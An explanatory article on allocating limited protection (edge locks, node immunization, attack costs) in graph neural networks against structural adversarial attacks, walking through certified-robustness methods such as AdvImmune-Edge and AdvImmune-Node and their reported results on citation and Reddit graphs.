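# Allocating limited protection in graph neural networks against structural attacks

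## Structural attacks on graph neural networks and the defender's budget

A graph neural network (GNN) is a machine-learning model for data that form a network, such as people joined by friendships, accounts joined by payments or papers joined by citations. It makes a prediction about each item using the item's own features and those of nearby items, passed along the connections. An attacker can therefore change a prediction by adding a few false connections or removing a few true ones, without altering the model. An operator can secure part of the network in advance, but lacks the resources to secure all of it and must choose what to protect. Researchers have proposed locking the connections or items selected by a worst-case calculation, making vulnerable items harder to tamper with, and using a simple rule that chooses what to protect based on how many connections each item has. Others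 propose leaving the graph as it is and making the model more robust instead.

### How the model classifies a node

A graph consists of nodes (the items) and edges (the connections). For $N$ nodes, the adjacency matrix $A$ is an $N \times N$ table with a 1 wherever an edge joins two nodes and a 0 everywhere else. A structural attack changes this table by adding or deleting edges, or by adding new nodes with their own edges. A node pair is any two nodes, whether or not an edge joins them. An attack on a pair adds the edge if it is missing and deletes it if it is present.

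Node pairs far outnumber edges. One common version of Cora, a citation graph used throughout this literature, has 2,485 nodes, 5,069 edges and about 3.1 million node pairs. Nearly every structural change an attacker could make to Cora would therefore add an edge rather than remove one.

In node classification, the model receives the whole graph, the features of every node and the correct class of a few nodes, and predicts the class of the rest. In *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, Kipf and Welling (2016) trained a model on 20 labelled papers per topic and predicted the topics of other papers from their words and citation links.

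Most GNNs do this by message passing. Bahi (2026), in *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains*, breaks one step into three operations: each neighbour sends a message computed from its current vector of numbers, the receiving node combines the messages in a way that ignores their order (a sum, a mean or a maximum), and it then updates its own vector with the result. In the graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling, one such step is

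$$H^{(l+1)} = \sigma\left(\tilde D^{-1/2}\,\tilde A\,\tilde D^{-1/2}\,H^{(l)}\,W^{(l)}\right), \qquad \tilde A = A + I.$$

Here $H^{(l)}$ holds one row of numbers for each node after $l$ steps, starting from the raw features. Adding the identity matrix $I$ to $A$ gives every node an edge to itself, so it keeps its own information. The diagonal matrix $\tilde D$ holds each node's degree, which is its number of edges, including the self-edge. Multiplying by the three matrices on the left replaces each node's row with a weighted sum of its own row and its neighbours' rows, where the weight between nodes $u$ and $v$ is $1/\sqrt{\tilde d_u \tilde d_v}$. $W^{(l)}$ contains the weights the model learns in training, and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function, usually one that sets negative numbers to zero. After the last step, the model turns each row into class probabilities.

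Adding an edge brings a new message to a node and raises that node's degree, which reduces the weight of every legitimate neighbour's message. Each message-passing step also reaches one edge further, so changes two edges away can influence a prediction in a model with two steps.

### What an attacker may change, and how much

Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann (2018) presented the first study of such attacks on GNNs in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data*, which introduced much of the vocabulary. They distinguished structure attacks, which alter $A$, from feature attacks, which alter node data. They also distinguished the nodes that the attacker wants the model to misclassify from the nodes that the attacker controls. These are the same node in a direct attack but different nodes in an influencer attack. For example, a fraudster might hijack some accounts and rewire them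 so that the model misjudges another account that the fraudster doesn't control. Protecting only the target node's edges would not prevent this.

An attacker may try to cause errors on particular nodes (a targeted attack) or to lower accuracy across the graph, wherever the errors fall (an untargeted attack).

Structural attacks also differ in timing. An evasion attack changes the graph on which an already trained model makes predictions, while a poisoning attack changes the graph before training, so the altered edges also affect the learned weights. Zügner and colleagues considered evasion unrealistic for node classification, because the nodes awaiting a prediction are usually already in the graph during training and the operator would retrain on the altered data. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, considered evasion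 the more practical threat and studied targeted evasion attacks. Which threat is more realistic presumably depends on how often the operator retrains. The measured difference in damage is modest, at least for very small attacks. When Ngo, Alom and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks*, let the 2018 attack change a single edge, it caused misclassification in 27.76% of cases under evasion and 32.48% under poisoning, averaged over three citation graphs and four undefended models.

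All of this assumes an attacker who can rewire the existing graph. Bahi cautions that a real attacker may not be able to, and *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) notes that changing existing elements requires permission and can set off alarms. Node injection avoids this problem by adding new nodes, for example by registering new accounts and connecting them to existing ones. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) describes a recent shift in research towards this kind of attack for that reason.

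An attacker with unlimited changes could rebuild the graph, so every analysis sets an attack budget. Bojchevski and Günnemann (2019), in *Certifiable Robustness to Graph Perturbations*, gave the usual formal version. Write $E$ for the original set of edges and $\tilde E$ for the set after the attack. The global budget $B$ limits the total number of additions and deletions:

$$|\tilde E \setminus E| + |E \setminus \tilde E| \le B.$$

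A local budget $b_v$ limits the number of edge changes at a single node $v$, so that an attacker cannot concentrate every change on one node. A local and a global budget can apply at the same time. For node injection, the budget limits the number of new nodes and the number of their edges, as in *JANUS* (2025). A third option is to assign each change a weight and cap the total weight.

Budgets don't specify what the attacker knows. Ngo and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attacker. White-box attackers have full access to the model, gray-box attackers have the training data and can build an imitation of the model, and black-box attackers see neither the model's parameters nor the labels. An adaptive attacker designs the attack with knowledge of the defence in place. A defender who plans for the worst case has to assume that the attacker is well informed.

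### Two false edges

A small example of the mechanism uses one step of message passing, with a plain mean instead of the GCN's degree-based weights. Each node has a single score, and a positive mean gives the correct class while a negative mean gives the wrong one. The target node has two neighbours, and all three nodes score +1, so the mean is +1.

Now an attacker with a global budget of two adds edges from the target to two nodes that score −2. The mean becomes

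$$\frac{1+1+1-2-2}{5} = \frac{3-4}{5} = -0.2,$$

and the prediction flips, although the target and both of its original neighbours are exactly as they were. Suppose instead that the defender has protected one of those two pairs. Only one false edge goes in, the mean is $(3-2)/4 = +0.25$, and the prediction holds.

The mean is itself a weak point. Chen and colleagues measured this with the breakdown point, a quantity from robust statistics that gives the smallest share of bad inputs that can push a result arbitrarily far from its true value. For the weighted mean in a GCN, it is $1/(n+1)$, where $n$ counts the target and its neighbours. This is the lowest possible for any method of combining messages. In the example, it is one input in four, and a single false neighbour scoring below −3 would have flipped the prediction.

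Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN on two citation graphs, Cora and Citeseer, and tested every possible change to a single edge at each node. Adding one edge was enough to change the prediction for 79.57% of nodes in Cora and 84.66% in Citeseer. Deleting one edge worked for only about 14% in each. Allowing both kinds of change raised neither total, so any node whose prediction could be changed by a deletion could also have it changed by an addition.

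Ngo and colleagues report much lower figures, again on an undefended GCN. With one edge to change, the best evasion attack flipped 32% of the chosen targets in Cora, 35% in Citeseer and 36% in PubMed. The two studies measured different things. The 2021 test searched exhaustively over all nodes, with access to the trained model. The 2026 benchmark ran practical attacks that work from an imitation of the model, against sets of 50 correctly classified nodes, and deliberately included nodes with many edges and nodes that the model classified with confidence. The higher figures are closer to the risk from a fully informed attacker, and the lower ones to what known gray-box methods achieve. The difference narrows with larger budgets. With five changes, attacks in the benchmark reached about 70% on Cora and Citeseer.

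### Three kinds of protection

The defender also has a budget, which limits how many node pairs or nodes the defender can make unmodifiable, or how much total extra effort the defender can require of the attacker for tampering.

Tao, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *Graph Adversarial Immunization for Certifiable Robustness*, call the first two immunization. An attacker cannot add or remove an edge between an immune pair of nodes. They suggest implementing this with a filter that blocks connections between specific nodes. They also mention credit scoring, where a lender could preserve the recorded relations between certain pairs of customers so that a fraudster cannot pass for a normal customer.

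Pair protection is precise but easy to get around. If the example contained a third node scoring −2, an attacker blocked from one pair would use the other two, and the protection would have no effect. Tao and colleagues point out that pair protection also cannot stop node injection, because the defender cannot lock a pair involving a node that does not exist yet.

Immunizing a node locks all of its pairs, including those with nodes that arrive later. Immunizing the target in the example keeps its mean at +1, however many hostile nodes there are. In Cora, immunizing one node locks 2,484 existing pairs. A social platform could approximate this by holding every addition or removal of a chosen account's links for manual review. A complete lock would also block new friends, whom the account's owner presumably wants, and the mathematics does not include this drawback.

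Cost allocation offers graded protection instead. *Value at Adversarial Risk* (Liao, Fu and colleagues, 2024) gives each node $i$ a cost $c_i$, so that changing the edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ uses $c_i + c_j$ of the attacker's budget. The paper's real-world measures are for computer networks, where nodes are devices and edges are traffic between them. They are firewalls that admit only trusted addresses, role-based access control and multi-factor authentication. If every node in the example costs 1 and the attacker has a budget of 4, each false edge costs 2 and the attacker can add both. If the target's cost is raised to 2, each edge costs 3, so the attacker can add only one and the prediction survives at +0.25.

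Under this pricing, an immune node is one whose cost exceeds the attacker's entire budget. An immune pair has no equivalent, because raising the cost of either endpoint also raises the cost of every other edge at that endpoint. Guarantees that rest on immunization assume that protection cannot fail, but most security measures in use make attacks harder without ruling them out. Multi-factor authentication, for example, makes an account harder to take over, but a determined attacker sometimes still succeeds.

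### The allocation problem

All three kinds of protection fit one statement:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \;\; \min_{\tilde G \in \mathcal{Q}(P)} \;\; U(\tilde G).$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U(\tilde G)$ measures how well the classifier does on the altered graph $\tilde G$. The set $\mathcal{Q}(P)$ contains every altered graph that the attacker can still produce within the attack budget once protection $P$ is in place, and more protection makes this set smaller. The minimum is the attacker's choice of the graph in that set on which the classifier does worst. The set $\mathcal{P}$ contains the protections within the defender's budget, which may limit the number of pairs, the number of nodes, or the total cost. The maximum is the defender's choice of the protection in $\mathcal{P}$ that leaves the best result after the attacker has done the most damage still possible.

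The inner minimum makes this harder than blocking an attack that has already been observed. In the example, protecting one hostile pair held the mean at +0.25 against an attacker who could only add edges. An attacker who can also delete edges can use the remaining change to cut off an honest neighbour, which leaves scores of +1, +1 and −2 and a mean of 0, a tie. Protecting an edge to an honest neighbour instead would be worse, because the attacker could then add both false edges and lower the mean to −0.2. With one pair to protect, the max-min value is therefore 0, and no choice makes the target safe. With two, the defender can lock out both hostile nodes. The attacker can then only delete honest neighbours, and the target still has its own +1.

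For a single node, the natural choice of $U$ is the margin, the model's raw score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class. The worst-case margin is the minimum over all permitted attacks. Bojchevski and Günnemann call a node certifiably robust when its worst-case margin is provably above zero, because then no attack within the budget can change the prediction. Their calculation holds the trained model fixed, so the certificate covers evasion but not retraining on the altered graph.

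For a whole graph, someone has to decide how to add nodes together. Tao and colleagues sum the worst-case margins:

$$\max_{P \in \mathcal{P}} \; \sum_{t} \; \min_{\tilde G \in \mathcal{Q}(P)} \; \min_{k \neq y_t} \; m_{y_t,k}(t, \tilde G),$$

where $m_{y_t,k}(t, \tilde G)$ is the lead of node $t$'s correct class $y_t$ over another class $k$. The minimum now sits inside the sum. Each node faces the attack that is worst for it in particular, although a real attacker has to settle on one altered graph for everybody, so the total errs on the side of caution. A sum also gives credit for widening the lead of a node that was already safe. A defender who cares about how many nodes are certifiably robust could prefer a different allocation from the one that maximizes this sum.

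Liao and colleagues formulate the same contest from the attacker's side. The attacker maximizes the model's classification error minus a penalty for the cost of the attack, and the defender sets the node costs to minimize that maximum.

Game theory can describe all of these versions. In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss, as happens here when the defender tries to maximize the same quantity that the attacker tries to minimize. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits first and the other responds after seeing the commitment. The max-min statement assumes this order, with the defender moving first. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to possible actions instead of fixing one. For example, a defender might inspect a different random selection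 of new links each day.

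## Protecting the node pairs that matter most in the worst case

One direct approach to the max-min problem is to calculate the worst attack that the attacker's budget permits, protect the node pair that contributes most to the damage, and repeat until the protection budget runs out. Tao and colleagues introduced this method in *Adversarial Immunization for Improving Certifiable Robustness on Graphs* (2020), a WSDM 2021 paper, and extended it in their 2023 journal article.

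The main argument for immunization is the strength of its guarantee. Defences built around known attacks tend to fail against new ones, but a certificate also covers permitted changes that no published attack would make. Immunization also does not change the graph or the model, so predictions on an unattacked graph stay the same.

Tao and colleagues illustrate this on the Karate club network, a graph of friendships among 34 club members in two classes. Protecting two edges made four more members certifiably robust. Each of those edges joins a member to one of the best-connected members of the same class. One edge joins node 28 to node 33. Node 28 is also connected to a member of the other class, and if an attacker deleted the edge to node 33, that neighbour would have too much influence on the prediction and the model might misclassify node 28. In the conference paper's version of the illustration,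 protecting three edges made nine more nodes robust, so the example is more useful for showing how protection works than for measuring how much it helps.

### A model with a solvable worst case

The guarantee requires a GNN simple enough for someone to calculate its worst case. Bojchevski and Günnemann used π-PPNP, a variant of an earlier model called PPNP. It separates two jobs that a GCN mixes together. First, a neural network looks at each node's own features and gives the node a raw score for every class. These scores form a matrix $H$ with one row per node and one column per class, and the graph plays no part in them. The model then spreads the scores over the graph:

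$$H^{\text{diff}} = \Pi H, \qquad \Pi = (1-\alpha)\left(I - \alpha D^{-1}A\right)^{-1}.$$

Row $v$ of the diffusion matrix $\Pi$ is the personalized PageRank of node $v$. It describes a random walk that starts at $v$ and, at each step, follows a random edge with probability $\alpha$ or jumps back to $v$ with probability $1-\alpha$. The entry $\Pi_{vj}$ is the long-run share of time the walk spends at node $j$. With $\alpha = 0.85$, the value in both papers' main experiments, the walk follows 5.7 edges on average before it jumps back, so a prediction can depend on nodes well beyond the two-edge reach of a two-layer GCN.

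Now take a target node $t$ with class $y$, and a rival class $k$. Every node $j$ in the graph has a lead $h_j = H_{j,y} - H_{j,k}$, which says how strongly its own features favour $y$ over $k$. The target's margin is the average of these leads, weighted by where the walk spends its time:

$$m_{y,k}(t) = \sum_j \Pi_{tj}\, h_j.$$

An attacker who alters only edges, after training, cannot change any $h_j$ and can only redirect the walk towards nodes with low or negative leads. An exact answer is possible because the margin is a linear function of the PageRank row.

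### Finding the worst permitted graph

Without a budget, an attacker who can modify $n$ node pairs can produce $2^n$ different graphs, far too many to check. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid this search by treating the attack as a Markov decision process, a standard model of sequential decisions. At each node, the attacker chooses which edges the walk can leave by. The edges are directed, so changing the edge from $i$ to $j$ affects only walks leaving $i$.

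Let $x_i$ be the total lead that a walk starting at $i$ collects, with each further step discounted by $\alpha$. Then

$$x_i = h_i + \alpha\,\bar{x}_i,$$

where $\bar{x}_i$ is the average of $x$ over the nodes that $i$'s edges lead to. The margin of node $i$ is $(1-\alpha)x_i$, so the attacker wants these values to be as low as possible.

The algorithm, policy iteration, starts from an arbitrary set of changes and solves the equations for $x$. It then scores every modifiable pair. Adding an edge from $i$ to $j$ scores $\bar{x}_i - x_j$, because the attacker gains by sending the walk to a node whose value is below the current average. Deleting an edge scores $x_j - \bar{x}_i$. At each node, the algorithm keeps the changes with the highest positive scores, up to the local budget, applies them to the original graph and solves for $x$ again. It stops when it selects the same changes twice in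 a row.

Suppose a node has three neighbours with $x$ values of 5, 3 and 1, which average 3. Two nodes that are not its neighbours have values of −7 and 2. The attacker may make two changes. Adding the edge to the −7 node scores 10, deleting the edge to the 5 node scores 2, and adding the edge to the 2 node scores 1. The algorithm picks the first two, and the average falls to $(3+1-7)/3 = -1$. In a full run the neighbours' values would also shift, so the algorithm has to repeat the calculation.

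Bojchevski and Günnemann prove that this procedure reaches the true worst case when only local budgets apply. They also show that the worst changes do not depend on where the walk starts, so one run for each ordered pair of classes covers every node in the graph. In these experiments, the Cora-ML citation graph has 2,810 nodes and seven classes, so it needs 42 runs.

A positive worst-case margin proves that the node is robust, and a negative one comes with a specific graph that changes the node's prediction. A global budget makes the problem computationally hard, so Bojchevski and Günnemann instead calculate a lower bound on the worst-case margin. If the bound is positive, the node is still certifiably robust, but a negative bound doesn't establish whether the node is vulnerable.

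Their experiments also suggest that nodes are most robust without protection when most nodes within two edges share their class. These nodes have the largest worst-case margins because most nodes the walk can reach from them still favour the right class.

### Choosing pairs one at a time

To add protection, Tao and colleagues use a mask, an $N \times N$ matrix $M$ that starts with a 1 in every position. A 0 marks a protected pair. Let $A'$ record the attacker's changes, with +1 for an added edge, −1 for a deleted edge and 0 for everything else. The model then receives the graph

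$$\hat{A} = A + A' \circ M,$$

where $\circ$ multiplies the two matrices entry by entry. Wherever $M$ has a 0, the attacker's change disappears and the original entry of $A$ remains. The defender's problem is to place at most $D_E$ zeros so that the sum of worst-case margins over all nodes, $J(M)$, is as large as possible.

Trying every set of $D_E$ pairs is out of the question, so their algorithm, AdvImmune-Edge, builds the set greedily:

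1. Calculate the worst permitted graph, given the pairs already protected.
2. For each node, find the rival class that leaves it the smallest margin.
3. Calculate the gradient of $J$ with respect to every entry of $M$.
4. Protect the unprotected pair with the largest negative gradient.
5. Return to step 2, and go back to step 1 only at regular intervals.

The gradient $\partial J/\partial M_{ij}$ measures how quickly the total would rise if $M_{ij}$ increased slightly. Protecting a pair cancels the attacker's change to it by lowering $M_{ij}$ from 1 to 0, which changes the total by roughly $-\partial J/\partial M_{ij}$. Protection should therefore raise the total if the gradient is negative and lower it if the gradient is positive. AdvImmune-Edge uses this estimate as each pair's value, $V_{ij} = -\partial J/\partial M_{ij}$, and takes the largest.

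For π-PPNP, this value has a fairly simple form. If the target nodes all share one class and one rival class, the chain rule gives

$$V_{ij} = -A'_{ij}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{d_i}\,(x_j - \bar{x}_i)\cdot\sum_t \Pi_{ti},$$

with everything on the right calculated on the attacked graph, and $d_i$ counting the edges that leave $i$. The last factor is the total time that walks from all the targets spend at $i$. The middle factor compares the altered edge's destination with $i$'s average neighbour. A pair is valuable, then, if many walks pass through $i$ and the attacker's change sends them somewhere much worse, or cuts them off from somewhere much better. Any pair that the current worst graph leaves unchanged has $A'_{ij} = 0$ and a value of exactly zero.

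The gradient is only an estimate and can mislead, as the small example shows. In the worst graph, the attacker has added the edge to the −7 node and deleted the edge to the 5 node. Both node values are 6 away from the new average of −1, so the formula gives the two pairs equal scores, but protecting them has different effects. If the defender locks out the −7 node, the attacker's best remaining option is to delete the edges to 5 and 3, which leaves an average of +1. If the defender locks the edge to the 5 node instead, the attacker adds the −7 node and deletes the edge to 3, which leaves an average of −1/3.

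The algorithm has to refresh the attack because an attacker who cannot use one pair turns to another, which may have had a value of zero until the first was locked. Tao and colleagues recalculate the worst graph about 100 times per run. The attack used to choose pairs still differs from the one the finished protection will face, but they consider this tolerable for pairs because only a few change between the two. That seems optimistic for their largest budget on Cora-ML, where 100 refreshes would mean protecting nearly 4,000 new pairs between recalculations. For whole nodes, where each choice locks thousands of pairs, they replaced the gradient with a direct recalculation.

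A poor estimate during the selection can waste protection, but it cannot cause a vulnerable node to be certified as robust. After choosing the pairs to protect, Tao and colleagues recalculate the worst case with the final protection in place and count only the nodes that withstand it.

### What 5% protection buys

Tao and colleagues tested AdvImmune-Edge on two citation graphs, Citeseer and Cora-ML, and on a Reddit graph whose nodes are posts. The attacker knew the data and the trained model and could add or delete any edge, within a local budget of $\max(d-6, 0)$ for each node of degree $d$. The attacker therefore could not alter the outgoing edges of nodes with degree six or less. The experiments used no global budget, which kept the certificates exact.

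The experiments measured margins from the class the model predicted on the clean graph, whether or not that class was correct. Some of the nodes counted as robust may therefore have been misclassified before any attack.

With 5% of node pairs protected, the number of robust nodes rose by 70% on Citeseer, 206% on Cora-ML and 93% on Reddit. These are relative gains. The number roughly tripled on Cora-ML, so no more than a third of its nodes were robust at the start.

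The comparison with simpler rules supports using the worst-case calculation. Choosing at random from the pairs that the worst graph alters did better on all three graphs than choosing at random from all pairs, so knowing the attack is useful even without a ranking. AdvImmune-Edge used the same knowledge and did much better still, which suggests that the gradient, though crude, ranks pairs well. Rules based on similarity did worse than a random choice among the attacked pairs, although they seem sensible. They locked edges between nodes of the same class with similar features and blocked edges between dissimilar nodes of different classes.

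Tao and colleagues also compared AdvImmune-Edge with robust training, which protects no node pairs and instead uses worst-case margins to train the model. Once AdvImmune-Edge protected 0.5% of pairs, it certified more nodes than either version of robust training. Robust training had a better average worst-case margin, which it optimizes directly.

How impressive these gains are depends on what the percentages count. The abstract of *Adversarial Immunization for Improving Certifiable Robustness on Graphs* gives its budget as "only 5% edges", while the journal article gives its own as 5% of node pairs. On a sparse graph, 5% of node pairs is far more than 5% of edges. A case study in the journal article gives 0.001% of Cora-ML's node pairs as about 79 pairs. Cora-ML has 2,810 nodes, so its adjacency matrix has $2{,}810^2$, or about 7.9 million, positions, and 0.001% of that is 79. The percentage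 therefore refers to every position in the matrix, with the pair from $i$ to $j$ counted separately from the pair from $j$ to $i$.

The table converts the budgets into absolute numbers. It assumes that the conference paper counted node pairs in the same way.

| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes | 2,110 | 2,810 | 3,069 |
| Edges | 3,668 | 7,981 | 7,009 |
| Conference: attacker only deletes, 5% of edges protected | 183 edges, +12% robust nodes | 399 edges, +42% | 350 edges, +65% |
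| Conference: attacker adds and deletes, 1% of pairs protected | 44,521 pairs, +32% | 78,961 pairs, +102% | 94,188 pairs, +46% |
| Journal: attacker adds and deletes, 5% of pairs protected | 222,605 pairs, +70% | 394,805 pairs, +206% | 470,938 pairs, +93% |

On Cora-ML, the journal paper's 5% is almost a thousand times the conference paper's 5% and nearly 50 times the number of edges in the graph. Even if locking a pair covered both directions, the protected pairs would outnumber the edges by about 25 to one. Most of the protection must therefore consist of preventing new edges from being added.

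No node's local budget exceeds its degree, and the degrees in Cora-ML add up to 15,962, so no single attack in these experiments could alter more than 15,962 directed pairs. The defender locked 394,805, about 25 times as many. The result is still not trivial, because the attacker could choose from millions of pairs and the defender had to anticipate the choice. But it is hard to accept Tao and colleagues' description of the budget as "affordable" without knowing how much effort a lock takes. If a lock is one more entry in an automatic filter, that many may be easy to maintain. However, they amount to about 140 forbidden connections per node in a graph where the average node has fewer than six neighbours, and some of those connections might have been legitimate ones that had not formed yet.

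Small budgets seem to gain more per protected pair. In the case study, protecting 79 pairs made 26 more nodes robust, or about three pairs per node. At the 5% budget, the 206% rise represents at most about 1,890 additional nodes, so each one took more than 200 pairs on average. The table also suggests diminishing returns. If both papers tested against the same attacker, five times as much protection only about doubled the gains. The 79-pair result is probably more relevant to a defender who has to review every pair by hand. Its gain is real but modest, since 26 nodes are less than 1% of the graph.

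The deletion-only results are the most favourable to a defender with few resources, since protecting 399 edges increased the number of robust nodes in Cora-ML by 42%. But the attacker in that test was much weaker, because deletions do less damage than additions and some edges could not be deleted at all. The conference paper followed Bojchevski and Günnemann in fixing the edges of a spanning tree, a minimal set of edges that keeps every node reachable. The tree has one edge fewer than the graph has nodes. On Citeseer, that would make 2,109 of the 3,668 edges safe without any action by the defender, and the 183 protected edges would be nearly 12% of those the attacker could still delete.

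In the case study, the edges that AdvImmune-Edge protects tend to join nodes that share few neighbours and have dissimilar features. About 60% join nodes of the same class, compared with over 80% of all edges in the graph. In pictures of the network, many of them spread out like spokes from a central node. The similarity rules favour edges between similar nodes, which helps explain why they perform poorly. Tao and colleagues suggest that AdvImmune-Edge protects so many dissimilar pairs because PageRank spreads scores so widely that even an edge between different classes can usefully change the weights elsewhere, but they leave the question open.

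### Beyond PageRank models

Tao and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on PPNP-like models. The certificate works because the margin is linear in PageRank, which is not true of an ordinary GCN because it applies a nonlinear function between its steps. Bojchevski and Günnemann extended the certificate to two other methods that spread labels or features by PageRank, but it still doesn't cover most GNNs in use. A defender with a GCN could still protect the pairs that AdvImmune-Edge selects for π-PPNP, but the certificate would not apply to the GCN, and the experiments don't show whether those pairs would still be a good choice.

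Even within the family, the gains may depend on $\alpha$. Bojchevski and Günnemann found that lowering $\alpha$, which shortens the walk, made many more nodes certifiably robust and reduced accuracy by at most 0.5%. They recommended the lowest value that keeps accuracy acceptable. Tao and colleagues kept $\alpha$ at 0.85 and locked hundreds of thousands of pairs. Lowering $\alpha$ might have provided some of the same robustness with little loss of accuracy. A comparison at a lower $\alpha$ would show how much.

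*Provable Adversarial Robustness for Group Equivariant Tasks* (2023) extends the certificate by adapting policy iteration to attacks in which changing some edges uses more of the attacker's budget than changing others. This could make it possible to certify a graph where protection makes changes use more of that budget without ruling any out.

*Collective Certified Robustness against Graph Injection Attacks* (2024) is less conservative than summing each node's own worst case. It calculates an upper limit on the number of predictions that a single attacked graph can disrupt, and so certifies considerably more nodes. The paper covers injected nodes, but the same point applies to AdvImmune-Edge. With local budgets alone, nodes with the same class and the same rival class already share a worst graph, so Cora-ML has at most 42 distinct worst graphs. A defender who prepares for all 42 may still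 use protection against combinations that cannot occur together.

*AGNNCert* (2025) differs most from the PageRank approach. It divides the graph into parts and uses message passing to derive guarantees against changes to nodes, edges and features. Like the other two, it certifies predictions but does not choose which node pairs to protect.

Immunization itself does not seem to have had a comparable extension. Tao and colleagues proposed combining it with randomized smoothing, which classifies many randomly altered copies of the graph and adopts the most common answer. Smoothing can certify almost any GNN, so it would remove the restriction to PageRank. But a smoothing certificate gives the number of changes a prediction can withstand without identifying the worst graph. AdvImmune-Edge needs that graph to calculate its gradients, so the combined method would have to select pairs in some other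 way.

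## Protecting whole nodes

Locks on existing node pairs don't stop an attacker who adds new nodes. *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* describes TIRBA, an attack that adds only one node with one edge and has access only to the model's prediction scores, but its success rate on the PubMed citation graph was close to 94%.

Tao and colleagues added node-level immunization to their journal article because immunizing a node also blocks edges from nodes that join later. TIRBA always connects its new node to the target, so immunizing the target would stop the attack. An attacker who knew the target was immunized could instead connect the new node to one of the target's neighbours, and a model with several message-passing steps would still carry the false information to the target.

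Immunizing a node therefore does not necessarily make it robust. In the Karate club network, immunizing two members made 11 more members certifiably robust against changes to the existing graph. One of the two, node 2, was still not robust, although its worst-case margin rose from −2.35 to −0.02. Tao and colleagues attribute its remaining vulnerability to its very low starting margin. The attacker could no longer change node 2's own edges but could still change other edges of the members around it.

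### How many pairs a node lock covers

Node-level immunization uses the same mask $M$ as pair protection, but builds it from a list of nodes. Let $m$ be a vector with a 0 for each immune node and a 1 for every other node. The mask is the outer product of this vector with itself:

$$M = m \otimes m, \qquad M_{ij} = m_i m_j.$$

An entry is 0 whenever either endpoint is immune. In a graph of three nodes where only the first is immune,

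$$m = \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\\1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M = \begin{pmatrix}0&0&0\\0&1&1\\0&1&1\end{pmatrix},$$

so protecting a third of the nodes locks five of the nine entries. In general, protecting a share $p$ of the nodes leaves $(1-p)^2$ of the entries open and locks $1-(1-p)^2$. At 5% of nodes, that is $1 - 0.95^2 = 9.75\%$ of all pairs.

A budget of "5%" locks almost twice as much of the graph when it counts nodes as when it counts pairs. On Cora-ML, the node budget covers about 770,000 positions in the matrix, compared with 394,805 for the pair budget. The two budgets also differ in effort, because the node budget involves about 140 decisions and the pair budget involves hundreds of thousands.

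### The moving worst case

The gradient method for pairs extends to nodes in principle. By the chain rule, the value of protecting node $i$ is the sum of the values of its pairs, in both directions, with nodes that are not yet immune:

$$V_i = \sum_j m_j\,(V_{ij} + V_{ji}).$$

This adds up the damage that the current worst attack does through node $i$. It does not account for how the attacker would respond to losing access to that node, and that response can reverse the ranking.

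Suppose three ordinary nodes each have two neighbours scoring 3, and each ordinary node's result is the mean of its neighbours' scores. Two hostile nodes, X and Y, score −7 and −6. The attacker may make one change at each ordinary node and does the most damage by connecting all three to X. Each mean then falls from 3 to $(3+3-7)/3 = -1/3$.

X is the best node to protect only if the attacker sticks to that plan. In that case, immunizing X cancels all three false edges and restores 10 points in total, while immunizing one ordinary node restores only 3⅓. But once X is immune, the attacker connects the three nodes to Y instead, and each mean rises only to 0, for a total gain of 1 point. Immunizing an ordinary node still gains 3⅓, because the attacker has no other way to lower that node's mean.

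This problem is worse for nodes than for pairs, so Tao and colleagues used the gradient only to narrow the choice of nodes, then recalculated the attack to make the final selection.

### How AdvImmune-Node chooses

Their algorithm, AdvImmune-Node, ranks nodes by robustness gain. For a node $j$, this is

$$\Delta_j = J(m^{j}) - J(m),$$

where $J$ is the sum of worst-case margins over the graph and $m^j$ is the current list of immune nodes with $j$ added. Each $J$ uses the worst graph for its own set of protections, so the gain already includes the attacker's response. The procedure is as follows:

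1. Calculate the gradient value $V$ of every node and keep the highest-ranked ones as candidates.
2. Immunize each candidate provisionally, find the new worst graph and record the gain.
3. Take the candidate with the largest recorded gain and recalculate its gain, given the nodes already immunized.
4. If its gain is still the largest on the list, immunize it and remove it from the list. Otherwise, return to step 3 with the corrected figure.
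5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the protection budget runs out.

Steps 3 and 4 are the lazy update. Suppose the recorded gains of the remaining candidates are 8, 7 and 5. The algorithm recalculates the first gain, which drops to 6, so the second candidate now leads. It then recalculates the second gain, which drops to 6.5 but is still the largest, so it immunizes that node without recalculating the third.

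Tao and colleagues report that each selection usually needed one or two recalculations and rarely three or four. On Cora-ML, each recalculation requires 42 runs of the worst-case algorithm. Choosing 140 nodes would take roughly 6,000 to 12,000 runs, plus the first pass over the candidates. Choosing 394,805 pairs in the same way would take at least 16 million runs, so they kept the cruder gradient method for pairs.

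The shortcuts could still miss good choices because the algorithm selects its candidates only at the start, using gradients from the original worst attack. In the example, the attacker does not use Y at first, so Y has a value of zero and may never become a candidate. Yet immunizing X and Y together would restore all 10 points, while immunizing two ordinary nodes would restore only 6⅔.

To test the shortcuts, Tao and colleagues ran a slower version that updated the gain of every node. With a budget of 0.5% of nodes, or 11 nodes, both versions chose the same set. Tao and colleagues call the slower version's choices "ground-truth immune nodes", but that version is also greedy. It adds one node at a time and never reconsiders earlier choices, so in the example it would also pick the ordinary nodes and miss the combination of X and Y. The test shows that the shortcuts lost nothing compared with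 full greedy selection at this small budget, but not how close either version came to the best possible set. The node count matches Citeseer, where there are about $10^{29}$ ways to choose 11 of the 2,110 nodes.

### What 5% of nodes buys

Tao and colleagues tested node protection with the same model, graphs and attacker they used for pair protection. The table compares the two at a nominal 5%, and the figures for locked positions are rounded for nodes.

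| | Citeseer | Cora-ML | Reddit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions locked by 5% of nodes | about 434,000 | about 770,000 | about 918,000 |
| Increase in robust nodes | 79% | 294% | 100% |
| Positions locked by 5% of pairs | 222,605 | 394,805 | 470,938 |
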